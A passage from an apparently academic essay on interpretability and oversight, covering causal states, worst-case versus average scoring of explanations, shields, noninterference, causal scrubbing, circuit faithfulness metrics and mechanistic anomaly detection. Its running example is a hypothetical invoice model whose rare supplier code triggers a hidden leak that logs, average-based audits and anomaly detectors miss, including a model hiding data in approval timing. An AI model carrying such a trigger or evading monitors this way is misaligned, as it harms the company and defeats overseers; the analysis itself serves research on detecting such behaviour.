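Causal states depend on the record they are computed from, and somebody decides what goes into it. Shalizi and Moore build this into their account of macrostates, the large-scale states of physics. An observer starts with variables that are measurable and interesting. If their present values don't predict their future as well as possible, the observer adds new variables or keeps track of the past. A magnet's response, for example, depends on its history of applied fields, but an observer who also measures the magnetisation no longer needs the history. The skier could similarly note whether each snowless day was sunny, and would then need three states instead of infinitely many. The process ends at the coarsest refinement of the original variables whose present value predicts its own future as well as possible.

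Once the observer has chosen a starting point, the system determines the rest. Shalizi and Moore write that "Nature has no preferred questions", though each question has a definite answer. Physicists have confirmed theories of a fluid's local densities as well as theories of its overall temperature and pressure. Shalizi and Moore note that if macrostates were purely objective, only one level of description could be right.

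Once an observer has chosen what to predict, the system determines the best partition, and the observer can be wrong about it, as the skier would be if they thought today's entry was enough. But different observables can give different partitions. If the company records fraud alerts as "closed", the causal states of the log merge clean and copied approvals, while the causal states of the traffic record separate them. Bisimulation and Nixon's quotient for limited observers also give a definite answer only after someone has chosen what counts as an observation.

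The other results have the same gap. Alice and Bob must already agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Shai and colleagues' networks learned the predictive states of the symbols they were trained to predict. A network trained only on the symbols "nice" and "bad" has no data from which to learn the difference between rain and snow.

### What would show that one observable is privileged

Predictive efficiency, the share of the information in a state that helps to predict the future, is one candidate for a standard that no observer chooses. Shalizi and Moore compute it for a cubic centimetre of argon. The gas's internal energy, measured every millisecond, carries 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 are predictive, an efficiency of 0.87. The complete state of the molecules has an efficiency of about 0.5, even at steps of a nanosecond. This helps explain why energy is a better variable than a list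 of molecular positions. But a variable can be efficient and still be irrelevant to a task, as kitchen wallpaper that never changes is to a dishwashing robot, even though its efficiency is 1.

Reuse across different systems would be stronger evidence that a variable is privileged. Temperature is useful in systems whose microscopic parts have almost nothing in common, and Shalizi and Moore admit they can't say why. A theory that predicted which variables would be this reusable, before anyone had tried them, would give grounds for calling them privileged.

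Researchers could also train networks on different records of one system, to predict different things, and check whether the networks form the same classes. Wentworth and Lorell cite work from 2024 suggesting that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. This convergence supports a privileged observable only to the extent that the networks had different data and goals, since networks with the same data and goals should agree anyway.

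For an overseer, the decisive test would be to plant harmful behaviours in models and then apply a method that derives a partition from the dynamics alone, with no information about the harm. Researchers would check whether the partition separated the planted behaviours from ordinary ones. If it did so reliably, the overseer could rely on partitions derived this way. None of the work on causal states or natural latents described here runs such a test, so somebody still has to decide that a leak is worth predicting, most obviously because of the damage it could do.

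## The view that possible harm decides: worst cases against averages

On the fifth view, two inputs, states or outputs may share a class only if no difference between them could matter for safety, however rare that difference is. An overseer who holds this view can group two invoices that differ only in letterhead, but she must separate an approval that leaks account details from one that doesn't, even if the leak happens once in ten years.

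This view conflicts with the usual way of scoring explanations, which averages over inputs. Suppose the rare supplier code appears on one invoice in a thousand, and a and b are independent fair coin flips. The model approves three invoices in four, so it copies details out on 0.001 × 0.75 = 0.075% of invoices. The researcher's rule agrees with the model on the other 99.925%, even when copying counts as a separate output. In a million invoices, the rule misses about 750 copies.

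The 99.925% agreement between the model and the rule also depends on how many invoices carry the code. A supplier who learns what the code does can print it on every invoice. If every invoice carries the code, the model and the rule agree only on rejections, which are 25% of the total, even though neither has changed.

### Errors in one direction only

One formal version of the view comes from reinforcement learning. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that discovers unsafe states only by reaching them. Their method builds a simplified model of what the agent has explored, and always keeps every unsafe state reached so far in a class labelled unsafe, though such a class may also contain safe states.

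We can apply the same invariant to a million invoices. The model rejects 250,000 of them, approves 749,250 without a leak and approves 750 with a leak.

| What the classes depend on | Class that needs the label "unsafe" | Leaks in it | Harmless invoices in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log entry | approve | 750 | 749,250 |
| The code | code present | 750 | 250 |
| Both | approve, code present | 750 | 0 |

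All three partitions satisfy the invariant, but coarser partitions cause more false alarms. Ji and Filieri let the user cap the share of safe states that may fall in unsafe classes. They draw boxes around the unsafe states and look for the smallest set of boxes that stays within the cap. A lower cap can require more boxes, and in general the cap can't be zero. To keep the number of classes manageable, they merge neighbouring classes that have the same label and nearly the same chances of leading to safe and unsafe classes. This tends to leave large classes far from danger and small ones near it.

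The agent then practises offline on small simulated problems built from the riskiest parts of the simplified model. In preliminary experiments, this reduced safety violations during exploration by an average of 40.3% compared with standard algorithms, while earning similar reward. But the invariant covers only harm that has already happened, because the method treats the whole state space as safe at the start. An agent that has never encountered the supplier code therefore has no box around that code.

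Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) take a more statistical approach in *SMARLA*, training a monitor to predict safety violations from merged states. They report accurate predictions about halfway through a run. They find merging by best action often too coarse for safety-critical settings, so they merge by Q* instead, rounding each action's value up to a multiple of a chosen step d. The resulting classes are finer but still come from the task, so the bit k, which recorded the invoice agent's past leaks, is lost again for every d.

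### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give a learning agent a shield, a small program that either removes unsafe actions from the agent's options or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The shield's designer supplies a safety rule, an observer function that labels each state of the environment, and an abstraction of how labels can follow one another under each action. The abstraction must be conservative, meaning it allows every label sequence that can occur and possibly some that can't.

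Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

To compute the shield, they treat the problem as a game. The environment chooses the next label, the agent chooses an action, and the agent wins if it stays safe forever. The shield allows exactly the actions after which the agent can still win, whatever the environment does. For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add six litres.

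The shield does not use probabilities. It would forbid opening the valve even if three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow were a one-in-a-billion event. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes no more than it must. Whenever it forbids an action, that action risks breaking the rule in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far. Although the agent's whole task is to save energy, the abstraction also omits how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, and the agent learns this by itself.

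If the invoice agent has a separate action called "approve and copy", a shield removes that action, whatever reward it earns. The case is harder if the agent only requests "approve" and the copying happens out of sight. A conservative abstraction would have to assume that a leak could follow any approval, so the shield would forbid all approvals, as in the first row of the table.

### Noninterference

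In computer security, Goguen and Meseguer introduced *noninterference* in 1982 for systems that several people share. Some users have high clearance and others low. For a sequence of commands w, let purge(w) be the same sequence without the high users' commands. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every w,

what the low users see after w = what they see after purge(w).

Command sequences that differ only in the high-clearance users' commands form a class, and the low-clearance observer must see the same thing for every sequence in a class. Because the observer may be an attacker, the designer wants the observer's partition to be coarse. One way to prove noninterference, similar to bisimulation, is to find a relation between states that look alike to the low-clearance observer and check that every command preserves it.

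In the invoice example, the account details are the high-clearance information and the outside address is the low-clearance observer. Two runs on invoice 001 that differ only in the account details should look the same from the outside address, but they don't, because the address receives the details. One such pair is enough to violate the condition, even though the code is rare.

The definition still depends on what the low users can see. A model that encoded the details in the timing of its approvals would pass if nobody had counted timing as an output. Noninterference is also so strict that a login screen violates it, because the response to a wrong guess reveals something about the password. Practical systems therefore permit some information flows, and someone has to decide which.

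### Causal scrubbing and its averages

Interpretability researchers have mostly tested explanations by average performance. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues published in 2022, is one of the more demanding versions. A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph that interprets it, and a map from the nodes of the smaller graph to parts of the network. An interchange intervention checks that an output changes as predicted, whereas scrubbing makes every replacement that the hypothesis calls harmless and checks that performance survives:

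1. Pick a reference input at random from the dataset.
2. Start at the network's output and work backwards. For each part that the hypothesis calls important, pick a random input on which the interpretation gives that part the same value as on the reference input.
3. For parts that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, use the activations from any random input.
4. Do the same for whatever feeds each important part, until the process reaches the inputs. One run can combine dozens of inputs.
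5. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the performance. On the usual scale, 100% is the intact network's performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled.

Redwood Research tried this on a small network that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Two versions of its hypothesis recovered 88% and 84% of performance, and a more specific version that combined them recovered 72%. A second network continued repeated sequences, predicting B after "A B … A". The simple explanation of how it does this recovered only 35%, but the researchers recovered 86% once they allowed information to flow through more pathways. The low first score was useful because it showed that a common explanation left out most of the mechanism.

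We can work out the result for the invoice network by hand. The hypothesis is that V determines the output and c is irrelevant, so each scrubbed run keeps the value of V and takes c from a random invoice. If performance means getting the log entry right, the hypothesis recovers 100% of it.

Now suppose we want to explain how often the model leaks. The intact and scrubbed models both copy on 0.075% of invoices, because a random invoice is as likely to carry the code as the original. The scrubbed model copies on the wrong invoices, but the average is the same, so the hypothesis that the code is irrelevant accounts perfectly for the leak rate.

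A stricter measure compares the outputs of the scrubbed and intact models invoice by invoice, and they agree 99.85% of the time. Shuffling the outputs would give 62.4% agreement, so the hypothesis recovers 99.6% of the difference between that and perfect agreement. On the 750 invoices in a million that really leak, the scrubbed model copies about one time in a thousand.

Redwood Research states that the method can fail to reject a hypothesis that is false or incomplete in important ways, and suggests letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way most changes the scrubbed behaviour. A few months after publication, one author wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the scores, and proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs on which the model fails. This is a better test for an overseer, since a researcher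 who claims to understand the invoice model should be able to produce an invoice that makes it leak.

### Circuit scores under other tests

Circuit scores are also averages, and they depend on how researchers replace the activity outside the circuit, a step called ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then rescored the circuit that GPT-2 small is thought to use to finish "John gave the drink to", which had scored 87% under the original procedure. Ablating single connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially, in one variant to a median well over 100%. Replacing activity with activity from another prompt, instead of with an average, lowered the score.

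Scores on individual prompts varied even more, with some in the tens of thousands of percent. The score divides the circuit's preference for the right name by the full model's, so it can be very large when the model barely prefers either name. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task. In one tiny network with a known algorithm, a certain connection carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activity with activity from another input, called resampling, changes nothing, so by that test the circuit doesn't need the connection. Replacing it with zeros removes the position information, so by that test the circuit does need it. Neither answer is wrong. Resampling ignores whatever is constant across the dataset, so using it is also a choice about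 which differences to ignore.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested worst cases directly. For three published circuits, it used a million pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair to complete and the other to supply the replacement activity. It measured the KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's next-word probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they differ.

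| Circuit's task | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete "John gave the drink to" | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Complete program documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Name a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The first circuit failed worst when the object was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that other parts of the model become active in such sentences. The third circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. So poor worst-case behaviour isn't inevitable, at least on narrow tasks.

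They also calculated that 1,049 independent samples let an auditor state an upper bound on the 99th percentile of the rule's error with 95% confidence. Even the 99.9th percentile would miss the invoice leak, which affects only 0.075% of invoices. An auditor could correctly report that the rule makes no error up to that percentile, even though the model leaks on 750 invoices in a million. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak, the auditor would need about 4,000 random invoices and a sensor that registers copying.

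The inputs that matter may also be missing from the dataset. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small networks to match closing brackets and then simplified part of their internal computation. When they kept only four dimensions of the numbers that steer the network's attention, the simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original stayed almost perfect, while the simplified version deviated considerably. Another simplified version did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. An overseer who relied on these versions would have underestimated the network in the first case and overestimated it in the second.

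### What newer work has found

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the usual circuit score picks the better of two circuits of equal size. A circuit counted as better if it reproduced more of the model's answers on new prompts or, for the year task, gave more valid answers. Among circuits from four automatic search methods, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. A better search can't fix this, because the error lies in the score that guides the search.

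The researchers attribute part of the error to the ablation itself. Replacing the activity outside a circuit gives the parts inside unusual inputs, which disrupt some circuits more than others. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 wrong rankings, which the researchers had chosen because they were persistent. When zeros replaced the outside activity on the task of naming a later year, the score ranked the worse of two edited circuits higher in 53.4% of pairs. In those pairs, the circuit ranked higher was 25.5 percentage points worse on average.

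Their standard is an average over 100 test prompts, which suits their question but not an overseer's. A random sample of 100 invoices has about a 7% chance of including a leak.

Other recent work gives reasons to distrust a single score. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on data of the kind used to find them. Of the 59 circuits found by one fast search method, 17 scored below 0.3, on a scale where the full model scores 1, and four did no better than a fully ablated model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that a poor circuit can still match the model on a particular input, because two different functions may happen to give the same output there. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, therefore evaluates circuits in six ways, including whether they are stable across samples and carry over to a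 related task. *Position* (2026) recommends tests on altered data where the proposed mechanism should still work but shortcuts should fail.

These remedies make a lucky score less likely, but they help with rare harm only if someone includes the dangerous inputs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises a related concern about proxy models, which are simpler networks that researchers train to imitate a model's internal activity and then study in its place. If researchers find no circuit for deception in the proxy, they have learned only that they could not find one there, and the original may still have one.

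### Proofs instead of samples

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that stay close to the model throughout a continuous region Z of inputs. If f_G is the model's output and f_C the circuit's, the requirement is

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where δ is a tolerance the researcher chooses. They join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. A verification program then either proves that the two outputs never differ by more than δ in the region, or fails to do so, in which case the search keeps the component it was about to remove.

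On four image benchmarks, ordinary sampling produced circuits that met the requirement in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. Every certified circuit met it, and the certified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging about 19 components instead of 16 on one benchmark. But finding one on that benchmark took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second, and Hadad and colleagues note that current verification tools are still limited for the most advanced models. The regions are also small neighbourhoods of chosen images, so a trigger that looks unlike any of those images lies outside all of them.

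In 2024, Gross and colleagues proposed *compact proofs*, which use an explanation to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some figure. Running the model on every input always gives the exact accuracy, but this takes a long time and requires no understanding. On their account, an explanation is good if it yields a much shorter proof with a bound that is still close to the true accuracy.

They tried this on tiny transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was noise with no evident structure. The proof must allow for each small irregularity separately, and these allowances add up over the course of the computation. Wu and colleagues later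 applied the method to networks that combine elements of a mathematical group. Their proofs took about a third as long as checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

A compact proof covers every input, but it bounds an average. A flawless proof that the invoice rule agrees with the model on at least 99.925% of traffic would still be consistent with the 750 leaks. To rule out such leaks, an overseer would need a proof that the model never copies details out. No such proof exists for this model, because the model does sometimes copy them out.

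### The same output for a different reason

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposes *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which uses explanations to detect when a model produces a familiar kind of output for a different reason. An overseer first collects trusted data on which the model's behaviour is acceptable and finds an explanation of that behaviour. When the model later produces the same kind of output on a new input, the overseer checks whether the same explanation accounts for it, and flags the output if it doesn't.

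A standard example is a camera that monitors a diamond. In the trusted data, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief puts a photograph in front of the lens, the picture is the same but its cause is different. Nobody has to anticipate the photograph, and Redwood Research points out that nobody has to understand the explanation either, provided that a computer can search for it and check it.

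Suppose the company trusts last year's approvals, none of which involved the code. The behaviour to explain is the log entry "approve", and the explanation is that V was 0. When invoice 001 arrives with the code, the log entry is again "approve" and V is again 0. Because the explanation still accounts for the entry, the alarm doesn't flag it, and the details leave the company. The alarm would detect a different fault, in which the code made the model approve an invoice with V = 1.

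A stricter explanation could also mention that the part of the network that detects the code was inactive throughout the trusted data. Then all 750 leaks would raise a flag, but the first invoice in a new currency might too. Miller and colleagues faced the same question of how much of a network's ordinary inactivity belongs in the explanation with the connection that carried only positions.

### The cost of keeping every difference

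The main objection to the fifth view is that almost any difference might matter for safety. Invoices with 100 yes/no features come in about 10³⁰ kinds, and any one of them could trigger harmful behaviour. An overseer who won't merge two kinds until she has ruled out a harmful difference between them may never merge any, and a description with 10³⁰ classes explains nothing. She could instead keep a few large classes and label them unsafe, but this leads to the shield that forbids every approval.

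Defenders can answer that the view concerns specified harms. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that the amount of computation a shield requires depends on the safety rule and a very abstract model of the system, not on details of the environment that are irrelevant to the rule. For the leak, it is enough to divide outputs into two classes, as the traffic monitor does, one for runs in which details leave the building and one for the rest.

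The answer works well for outputs but much less well for inputs. A monitor can detect copying without a theory of when it happens. To predict copying, or prove that it can't happen, the overseer has to find the one feature in 100, or the combination of features, that triggers it. And a shield that keeps the tank from overflowing won't keep the water from scalding someone unless the designer planned for that.

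A compromise is to keep the averages but weight errors by the harm they do. If a correct decision is worth €2 to the company and a leak costs €5,000, a million invoices bring in at most €2 million, while the 750 leaks among them cost €3.75 million. The model then fails on the weighted average despite a plain average of 99.925%, and differences that are both rare and trivial have almost no effect on the result. This weighting is reasonable for accidents, whose frequency stays roughly the same from year to year, but poor for a trigger that somebody can pull on purpose. Once the supplier prints the code on every invoice, the model leaks 750,000 times in a million.

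## Do causal tests rule out wrong explanations?

Causal tests can refute some algorithms. For example, a swap refuted the claim that the invoice network rejects every high amount. But in a trained network, the researcher usually has to search for the alignment map, and a search with enough freedom can find one that makes a wrong algorithm pass the test.

Wrong algorithms are troublesome when they give the right outputs by steps the network doesn't take. Suppose someone proposes that the invoice network computes a parity bit P, which is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, and then rejects if P = 1 and a = 1. This gives the correct log entry on all eight invoices, but the network stores V instead, and a swap shows the difference. With base invoice 110 and source 010, the parity algorithm predicts a rejection, because P is 1 on the source and a is 1 on the base. The network approves, because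 V is 0 on both invoices. The parity algorithm predicts the result correctly for 48 of the 64 pairs, whether the researcher swaps V, c or both, while the rule that uses V is correct for all 64.

### When the map can be anything

The parity algorithm fails only because the researcher used a simple map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any map that translates each hidden state into a list of numbers and back again without loss. They prove that with such a map the network passes every interchange intervention for any algorithm, provided that five conditions hold:

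1. The possible inputs can form a list, even an endless one, as texts and digital images can.
2. No two inputs lead to the same hidden state at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that clearly produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
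5. The network gives the right output on every ordinary input, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The second condition holds almost surely for transformers with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

To see how the proof works, we can make the parity algorithm pass the causal test. Suppose the network's hidden state also keeps traces of a and b, so that each of the eight invoices has a different hidden state. We choose a map that turns each hidden state into two numbers, each of which identifies the invoice on its own. The first number can stand for P because the invoice determines P.

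Swapping the first number between two different invoices gives a mixed pair, such as "010" with "110", that no invoice produces naturally. There are 56 mixed pairs. To let the network finish its computation, we must translate each mixed pair back into a hidden state, and nothing so far determines which one. For each pair, we pick an unused hidden state from which the network happens to give the output that the parity algorithm predicts. For "010" with "110", we pick one that leads to a rejection. The parity algorithm now scores 64/64.

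The same construction works for an infinite list of inputs. The mixed combinations can still be listed, but the hidden states that lead to any given output are too numerous to list, so we never run out of hidden states. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to carry earlier values forward.

A map of this kind is a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's predictions, so a perfect score is not evidence about the network's steps. With unrestricted maps, a causal test can reject only algorithms that give wrong outputs, which a simple comparison of outputs can also reject. For example, the researcher's short rule still can't score above 61/64 when copying counts as an output.

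### What trained maps can do

The theorem doesn't establish that training can find such a map. To test this, Sutter and colleagues used small reversible neural networks as alignment maps on the earlier task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The algorithm's variables were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones when the maps were rotations, but the non-linear maps gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the kind of map. The most complex map also scored above 80% on a network with random weights.

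They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names, and uses it to choose which name to output. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learn the task. Yet the maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size.

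The fifth condition fails for an untrained model, so the theorem doesn't cover this result. The score is possible because a swap between two different sentences creates a mixed state, which the map can translate into a state that gives the right name, even though the untouched model may get both sentences wrong. In effect, the map has learned the task, and the model only provides its inputs.

The 410-million-parameter model starts doing the task around training step 3,000. How well a map fits before and after that point depends on how complex the map is.

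| Alignment map | Fit to the model during training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout, even before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | becomes perfect as training proceeds |
| Linear | close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and follows the model's own accuracy |

Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read the last row as evidence that the trained model stores the variable linearly, but they say they can't justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of a task.

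Other researchers have found information that networks seem to store non-linearly, such as days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix. An observer who allows only linear maps may miss such variables, but one who allows any map can confirm any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*.

In practice, the search accepts fewer algorithms than the theorem allows. One algorithm for the equality task keeps a copy of the first object and then computes the answer directly. It stayed near 50% with every map the researchers trained. They attribute this to their maps' limited capacity, since the network's hidden states seem to contain the object's identity.

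### Many explanations with simple maps

Problems can also arise without powerful maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studies networks small enough for researchers to check the candidates one by one, and it matches variables only to groups of neurons. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, the same function as the parity bit P.

The researchers first ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates whose values fit the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

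They also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network. A network of this depth could implement 56 different formulas for XOR. They picked two algorithms by hand and looked for groups of neurons where interchange interventions gave perfect accuracy. They found 159 placements, some for each algorithm.

These explanations conflict. One person might compute XOR as "x or y, but not both", and another as "x without y, or y without x". Both get the same answer, but they work out different intermediate facts. If an explanation of a network is supposed to identify the intermediate facts the network works out, at most one of these can be complete and correct for a given set of neurons.

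Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that left out too little of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

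Ambiguity is easy to find in XOR because its four possible inputs give only 16 ordered pairs for a swap, leaving few tests to separate the candidates. The researchers also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. But that result is about circuits, and it doesn't show how many algorithms would pass swap tests on a task with richer inputs.

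### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* how a causal test that uses a linear map can accept a wrong algorithm. They imagine a language model that handles English grammar correctly and add one neuron to it. The neuron is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so adding it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

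Consider the absurd algorithm "masculine subjects take *is*, feminine subjects take *are*". Suppose the model also has a direction that controls the verb, where negative values produce a singular verb and positive values a plural one, and that every singular subject has the value −0.5 along it. If we write gender first and number second, "the man next to the counter" is at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman next to the counter" is at (1, −0.5).

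The researcher swaps the component along the diagonal between the two directions. The states differ by 2 in gender and not at all in number, but the swap changes both by 1. The man's state moves to (0, 0.5), and the model continues with "are". Gender appears to control the verb, although the gender neuron isn't connected to anything.

A *parasite feature* joins a direction that distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. The theorem in *Parasite Features* gives three conditions under which some invertible linear map can make this connection:

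- **Steering.** Pushing the hidden state far enough one way along some direction gives one output, and pushing it far enough the other way gives the other.
- **Discrimination.** Along another direction, the two kinds of input lie on opposite sides of zero, with a clear margin.
- **Separation.** Inputs of the same kind lie close together along the second direction, compared with how far the states naturally lie from the steering thresholds. The two directions must also not be parallel.

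The last condition is needed because the map must scale the difference between the two kinds of input enough to push a state over the steering threshold, and it scales differences within each kind by the same factor. Suppose the two kinds are at least 2 units apart and the largest push needed is 0.7, so the factor is 0.35. If inputs of the same kind differ by up to 0.5, swapping them moves a state by at most 0.175, which won't carry it across a threshold if every state is more than 0.175 from one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions.

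A search for parasite features in real models used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole hidden state and then applies an invertible linear map to just two coordinates. In Pythia 1B, such maps made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, and the effect held on sentences not used in the search.

Nobody would propose that algorithm, and comparing its ordinary outputs with the model's refutes it, because the model writes "the woman is". The second task is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible and its outputs are right. To add two-digit numbers, a model might compute a carry bit that is 1 when the last digits add up to more than 9. If so, replacing the carry bit in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. An interpretability benchmark had proposed this algorithm, but rotations could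 not find the bit in Llama 3.1 8B. The more flexible maps found a subspace where the swaps worked.

Two further checks suggest that the subspace isn't how the model carries. When the researchers moved hidden states around in it, one diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while the perpendicular diagonal controlled whether the answer moved up or down by 10. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

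The researchers also removed the subspace. The model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12% on average. The drop is slightly larger than the variation among the random removals, which was about 0.13 points, so the subspace may contribute slightly to addition. But if it held the only copy of the carry bit, removing it should have lowered accuracy by far more than 0.3 points, because about half of all two-digit sums need a carry. The test is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't rely on the subspace for carrying, because language models can compensate for missing parts.

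### Directions that the network ignores

An earlier dispute concerned a special case of this problem. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", which combine two directions in a network's hidden state. The first varies between inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant: it hardly varies across ordinary inputs but would change the output if activated. Swapping values along a direction between the two uses the difference in the first to activate the second. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues considered the resulting explanation unfaithful because it relies on a direction that doesn't affect the network's output.

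Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Suppose a network stores a variable by changing two neurons together, but only the first affects later layers. The second is still part of how the network stores the variable, so a faithful swap may well include it. Wu and colleagues also argued that the explanations their method produces still let people predict and control the model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* argues that the dispute is resolved once both sides state what they want from an explanation.

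Someone who wants to steer a model can use a parasite feature, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the model computes a carry bit. Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept that using a direction the model ignores isn't a fault in itself. They object to joining two directions that are unrelated in the model's own computation, whether or not the model ignores one of them. This is a better criterion, but it is hard to apply, and they admit that they have no general definition of when two directions operate independently.

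*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* makes the dependence on the observer's purpose more precise. Let ψ be the part of the network that follows the intervention, and X a set of hidden states. The *behavioural null-space* is the set of changes that never affect the result:

N(ψ, X) = { v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X }.

A swap that moves a hidden state outside its natural range is harmless to claims about ψ as a whole if the departure lies in this set. It can still mislead claims about one layer inside ψ, because that layer may react to the change before a later layer cancels it. A researcher may also want to make such a change on purpose, to check that the network ignores it. So no single list of harmless departures works for every claim.

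The null-space also depends on which outputs count. If an observer sees only the log, every change to c in the invoice network lies in the null-space, so the observer could call a swap harmless even though it starts a leak.

Other departures activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use. In one constructed example, a network recognises class A through either of two units. A researcher adds the average difference between the classes to inputs of class B, and the network then answers A for all of them. But for one kind of input, it does so only through a third unit that no natural input activates. The result looks like confirmation but gives little evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

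The same altered state can also hide a change that appears only in another context. In an extended version of the example, the altered network still answers A while a context signal is below 0.75, but switches to a third class, C, above that. Without the alteration, the signal would have to exceed 1 to produce C. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would call the intervention safe.

### Which replies help against which problem

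Defenders of causal tests have three replies, which address different problems. They can restrict the map, require a stricter test, or accept that several explanations may pass.

| Reply | Unrestricted maps fit any algorithm | Simple maps fit many algorithms | Parasite features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the map's complexity | works | doesn't help | helps in some cases |
| Test on new inputs | works against maps learned from examples | little use when the task has only a few inputs | new examples of the same kind don't help |
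| Check that the model needs the supposed variable | doesn't help | may reject every candidate | worked for the carry bit |
| Keep altered states close to natural ones | untested | doesn't help | limited |
| Accept several explanations | doesn't help | works for some purposes | doesn't help |

**Limiting the map** rules out the lookup tables in the theorem. To decide how much complexity is too much, an observer can run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. The eight-layer maps scored 100% on such models, so the same score on a trained model is not evidence that the explanation is right. Researchers who trained probes argued years earlier about a similar problem, that probes can memorise their answers. They proposed controls for memorisation and ways to weigh accuracy against complexity, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues say the debate was never settled.

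Limiting the maps' complexity does not help with the XOR networks, where the maps were already simple. It did prevent the parasitic carry bit, since rotations alone could not find it. But the model might still store a real carry bit in some non-linear form, and the limit would then make the test miss it.

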